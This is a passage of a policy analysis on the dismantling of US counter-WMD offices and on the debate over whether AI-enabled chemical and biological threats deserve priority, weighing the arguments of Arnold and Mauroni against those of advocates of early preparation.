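The FBI set up its WMD Directorate in 2006. In 2022 the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page still described it as part of the National Security Branch, which also handles terrorism and spying. The FBI's March 2026 budget request lists the branch's divisions without the directorate (FBI, 2026). The directorate's work is now a program inside the Counterterrorism Division.

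The merger didn't necessarily reduce the number of specialists. The FBI says the program still combines investigators, intelligence analysts and scientists. But the budget request groups the program with counterterrorism, counterintelligence and some cyber work, and the group's totals of about 13,000 positions and $4.2 billion don't show whether the WMD staff has grown or shrunk. The head of the program also has to compete for attention inside a division whose usual cases involve guns, bombs and vehicles.

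*Failure to Protect*, a report issued in July 2026 by the Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, treats the two changes together and concludes that the government no longer has an office "focused specifically on CBRN threats to the homeland". This accurately describes the organization charts, but it could suggest that the work has stopped, when much of it continues elsewhere. The report is also partisan, and its source for the closure of the CWMD Office is an article from June 2025, when the closure was only a proposal. The spending law is better evidence for the closure.

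The Democrats' complaint about divided attention is harder to answer. Before the CWMD Office closed, the administration had its head run FEMA as well, so one person was in charge of both countering WMD terrorism and disaster relief. The committee's minority also reports that the Homeland Security intelligence office lost 300 staff and that the Justice Department's National Security Division lost nearly 38% of its personnel. Neither office works only on WMD, but the cuts affect WMD cases.

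Less is public about the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence on weapons of mass destruction under the Director of National Intelligence. In their August essay *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) name it among the bodies that the administration has taken steps to "downsize and eliminate". They don't say whether the center was downsized or eliminated, or how many people it lost. April Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years, and Al Mauroni, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for a single WMD strategy, has spent 40 years in chemical and biological defense.

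Arnold and Mauroni also describe cuts at the military's schools. The National Defense University shrank the WMD center that had run the 2016 workshop on emerging technologies and placed it under a larger institute. The Air Force closed its Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies in 2025 to save money, although the center cost little.

### Losses before 2025

The decline began well before Trump's second term, under presidents of both parties:

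| Body or activity | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report on the government's counterproliferation programs | Congress ended it | 2013 |
| Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, which advised the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | The Pentagon closed it | 2019 |
| Annual military conferences on countering WMD | Special Operations Command cancelled them | After 2023 |
| University of Maryland database of CBRN cases involving terrorists and other non-state actors | The government stopped funding it | 2024 |
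| Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies | The Air Force closed it | 2025 |
| FBI WMD Directorate | The FBI made it a program of the Counterterrorism Division | By March 2026 |
| CWMD Office | DHS divided it among seven of its components, with Congress's approval | By May 2026 |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | The administration cut or closed it | By August 2026 |
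| National Defense University's WMD center | The university cut it and moved it | By August 2026 |

The counter-WMD conferences may be the least obvious loss. From 2008 to 2017, U.S. Strategic Command used them to bring together mid-level staff who wrote policy and technical staff who understood the weapons. The attendees agreed on the most urgent problems and sent recommendations to the Pentagon council that sets priorities for military equipment. Special Operations Command took over counter-WMD work in 2018, and Arnold and Mauroni say the conferences then lost momentum.

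Conferences and annual reports are easy to cut because losing them causes no immediate, visible harm. The harm comes later, when officials face an unfamiliar claim, such as that a chatbot can teach someone to make a virus, and don't know whom to ask.

### The argument that AI is a distraction

Arnold and Mauroni think this shortage of specialists helps explain why imagined AI attacks have become so prominent. There have been few real CBRN attacks to learn from, and governments keep most of what they know about foreign weapons secret. As a result, almost any scenario can sound reasonable unless an expert points out which step wouldn't work.

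Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when people from other fields led much of the public debate about terrorists and WMD, often using untested scenarios. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no such weapons, policymakers lost interest in the subject. Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran kept developing or using unconventional weapons, and the United States improvised its response to Syria's chemical attacks.

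Their best argument is that concentrating on AI could take money from defenses against existing threats. Russia is now using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and China's military is rethinking biological warfare. If the Pentagon has to spread the same budget over a longer list of possible weapons, it will have less for the masks, detectors and medicines that soldiers need against known ones.

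Arnold and Mauroni accept that concerns about AI "may be valid", but they object to letting a hypothetical threat replace existing ones before anyone has produced a threat assessment that goes beyond a proof of concept. Their title refers to the difference between possible and plausible scenarios. A scenario is possible if science doesn't rule it out, but it is plausible only if an attacker would want to carry it out and could complete every stage.

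Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must take a weapon through the five stages that Bajema and Zarka describe, from research to delivery, and has a 50% chance of success at each. The whole attempt would succeed only about 3% of the time, even though no single stage looks very hard.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% at all five stages | 3% |
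| AI raises research to 70%, the rest stay at 50% | 4% |
| AI raises all five stages to 70% | 17% |

Arnold and Mauroni are right that AI changes little if it helps only with research, but if it gives modest help at every stage, the danger grows more than fivefold, even though no single improvement looks dramatic. The Active Site trial slightly supports the second possibility, because participants with AI did slightly better at nearly every step. However, the trial left out acquisition and delivery, where an attacker may be most likely to fail.

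### Have AI fears taken money from other threats?

Arnold and Mauroni complain that budgets don't match strategies. Presidents and defense secretaries have repeatedly described chemical and biological weapons as a grave danger, yet the Pentagon's budget for defending against them has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, through the warnings about Iraq and through Syria's chemical attacks. If that budget figure isn't adjusted for inflation, price increases of 2.5% a year would have reduced its purchasing power by about 39%.

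Flat spending shows that strong language in a strategy rarely brings more money. The White House's counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 is a recent example. According to the Senate committee's minority, it highlights the danger of terrorists getting WMD, and it came out in the same month that Coyle reported the end of the CWMD Office. Flat spending doesn't prove that the budget is too small, however, since the strategies might have exaggerated the danger.

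The same evidence weakens the claim that AI is crowding out older threats, at least in funding. If funding for chemical and biological defense has been flat for two decades, AI can't have caused most of that. The 2023 Pentagon strategy came with no visible program on AI misuse. CAISI's whole budget is less than 3% of what Congress gave to the CWMD Office's former functions.

Fear of AI was also not the reason the offices closed. An administration that was very worried about AI would have had strong reason to keep the people who wrote the 2024 report.

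Arnold and Mauroni make a stronger argument about officials' attention. A senior official can read only so many briefings, and a scenario about an engineered plague is more memorable than a report on the shelf life of gas masks. Arnold and Mauroni also describe "mission creep", in which an office stretches its mandate to suit political aims without asking Congress for more money. For instance, the vague word "biothreat" lets the Pentagon spend defense funds on natural outbreaks. Offices could use the term "AI" in the same way, since they can claim that almost any project has some connection with it.

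### The argument for preparing early

Authors at RAND, the Federation of American Scientists and Harvard's Belfer Center argued in 2026 that the barriers to making weapons of mass destruction are falling and that preparation is lagging. The claim about preparation is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how dangerous today's models are.

Defenses take years to build, as the slow progress of DNA screening showed, while AI developers release new models every few months. Officials who wait for a real attack to prove the risk will start building defenses too late.

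Callahan argues for her old office on similar grounds. She writes that her staff studied how AI "could eventually lower the barriers" to weapons that had been too complex for terrorists. She calls the office an insurance policy, with a small annual cost, against an attack that might kill thousands. She also mentions a threat that needs no advanced AI, from farm drones already on sale that can spray hundreds of gallons of chemicals in minutes.

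The insurance argument could justify spending on any disaster anyone can imagine. A government can't insure against them all, so it still has to judge which are likely enough to justify the expense, and Arnold and Mauroni say that judgement is missing.

Their own standard, that new scenarios should rest on strong evidence from real incidents, has the opposite problem. It is reasonable for a threat that would begin with small attacks and grow, but a pandemic might give no such warning. When the first incident could kill a great many people, officials need to act on weaker evidence, such as laboratory trials and the steady improvement of models on related tasks.

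DNA screening, air monitoring and hospital preparedness are worth paying for whichever side is right, because they help against old biological weapons as well as new ones. Hospitals would also need much of the same equipment after a chemical attack. The two sides disagree more sharply over spending that makes sense only if AI is a serious danger, such as secure facilities for testing models' ability to answer questions about pathogens.

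### What evidence could settle it

Arnold and Mauroni don't say how strong a threat assessment would have to be before AI deserved equal priority. A fair test would be whether attackers had used a model to solve a technical problem they were stuck on. Another would be whether, in a large laboratory trial using current models, far more novices finished the whole task with AI than without it.

Those who want AI to get more priority should also be prepared to change their minds. The case for special measures against chatbots would be much weaker if several large trials found that the newest models gave almost no benefit in the laboratory, or if many plotters over a long period had used AI and still failed at the same stages as before. An absence of known plots would be less convincing, because investigators might have missed some.

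The University of Maryland's CBRN database kept that record. Its team still gathers cases but can no longer afford to maintain the database. The administration also cancelled a contract for another Maryland database, on terrorism and targeted violence in general. The university found other money for it, but the Senate committee's minority reports that the database's team has had to leave out attackers' motives. An analyst would need that information to estimate how many people want such weapons.

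Restoring this data would be cheap compared with most counter-WMD programs. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies pay for the CBRN database if they are serious about reducing risk. A company might prefer results that made its products look harmless, so the university would need full control over what it recorded and published.

### Who is left to make the assessment

The cuts to counter-WMD offices have hurt both sides' arguments, because both need experts who understand the weapons and can say which AI scenarios would work. Arnold and Mauroni want these experts to test the assumptions behind each scenario, and anyone who thinks the barriers are falling needs them to show where and by how much.

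The loss of these offices may also make work harder for CAISI, which borrows weapons specialists from Homeland Security and other agencies. The CWMD Office would also have been the natural choice to write the part on CBRN weapons in a proposed yearly public assessment of terrorists' use of AI. If the bill requiring that assessment becomes law, the new coordinator's small risk assessment unit will probably have to write that part instead.

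Arnold and Mauroni doubt that the government will reopen offices soon, so most of their remedies are modest. They want medical, intelligence and defense specialists to talk to one another more often, and they want the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to teach policymakers how to question worst-case scenarios. They want the Pentagon's assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defense to advocate for the subject, perhaps by reviving the university center or the conferences. They also suggest that Anthropic add experts on biology or biological weapons to the council of former officials that advises it on national security.

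Outside advisers can help a company understand its own product, but they can't replace government analysts, who see intelligence about what particular groups are trying to do. Those analysts must also be free to report unwelcome conclusions. The Senate committee's minority says that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, fired the heads of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the Annual Threat Assessment, after a leaked analysis contradicted the administration's position on a Venezuelan gang. Analysts who remember those firings may hesitate to call AI a serious weapons risk if the White House is promoting the industry, or to call the risk small if a later White House has based its policy on the danger.
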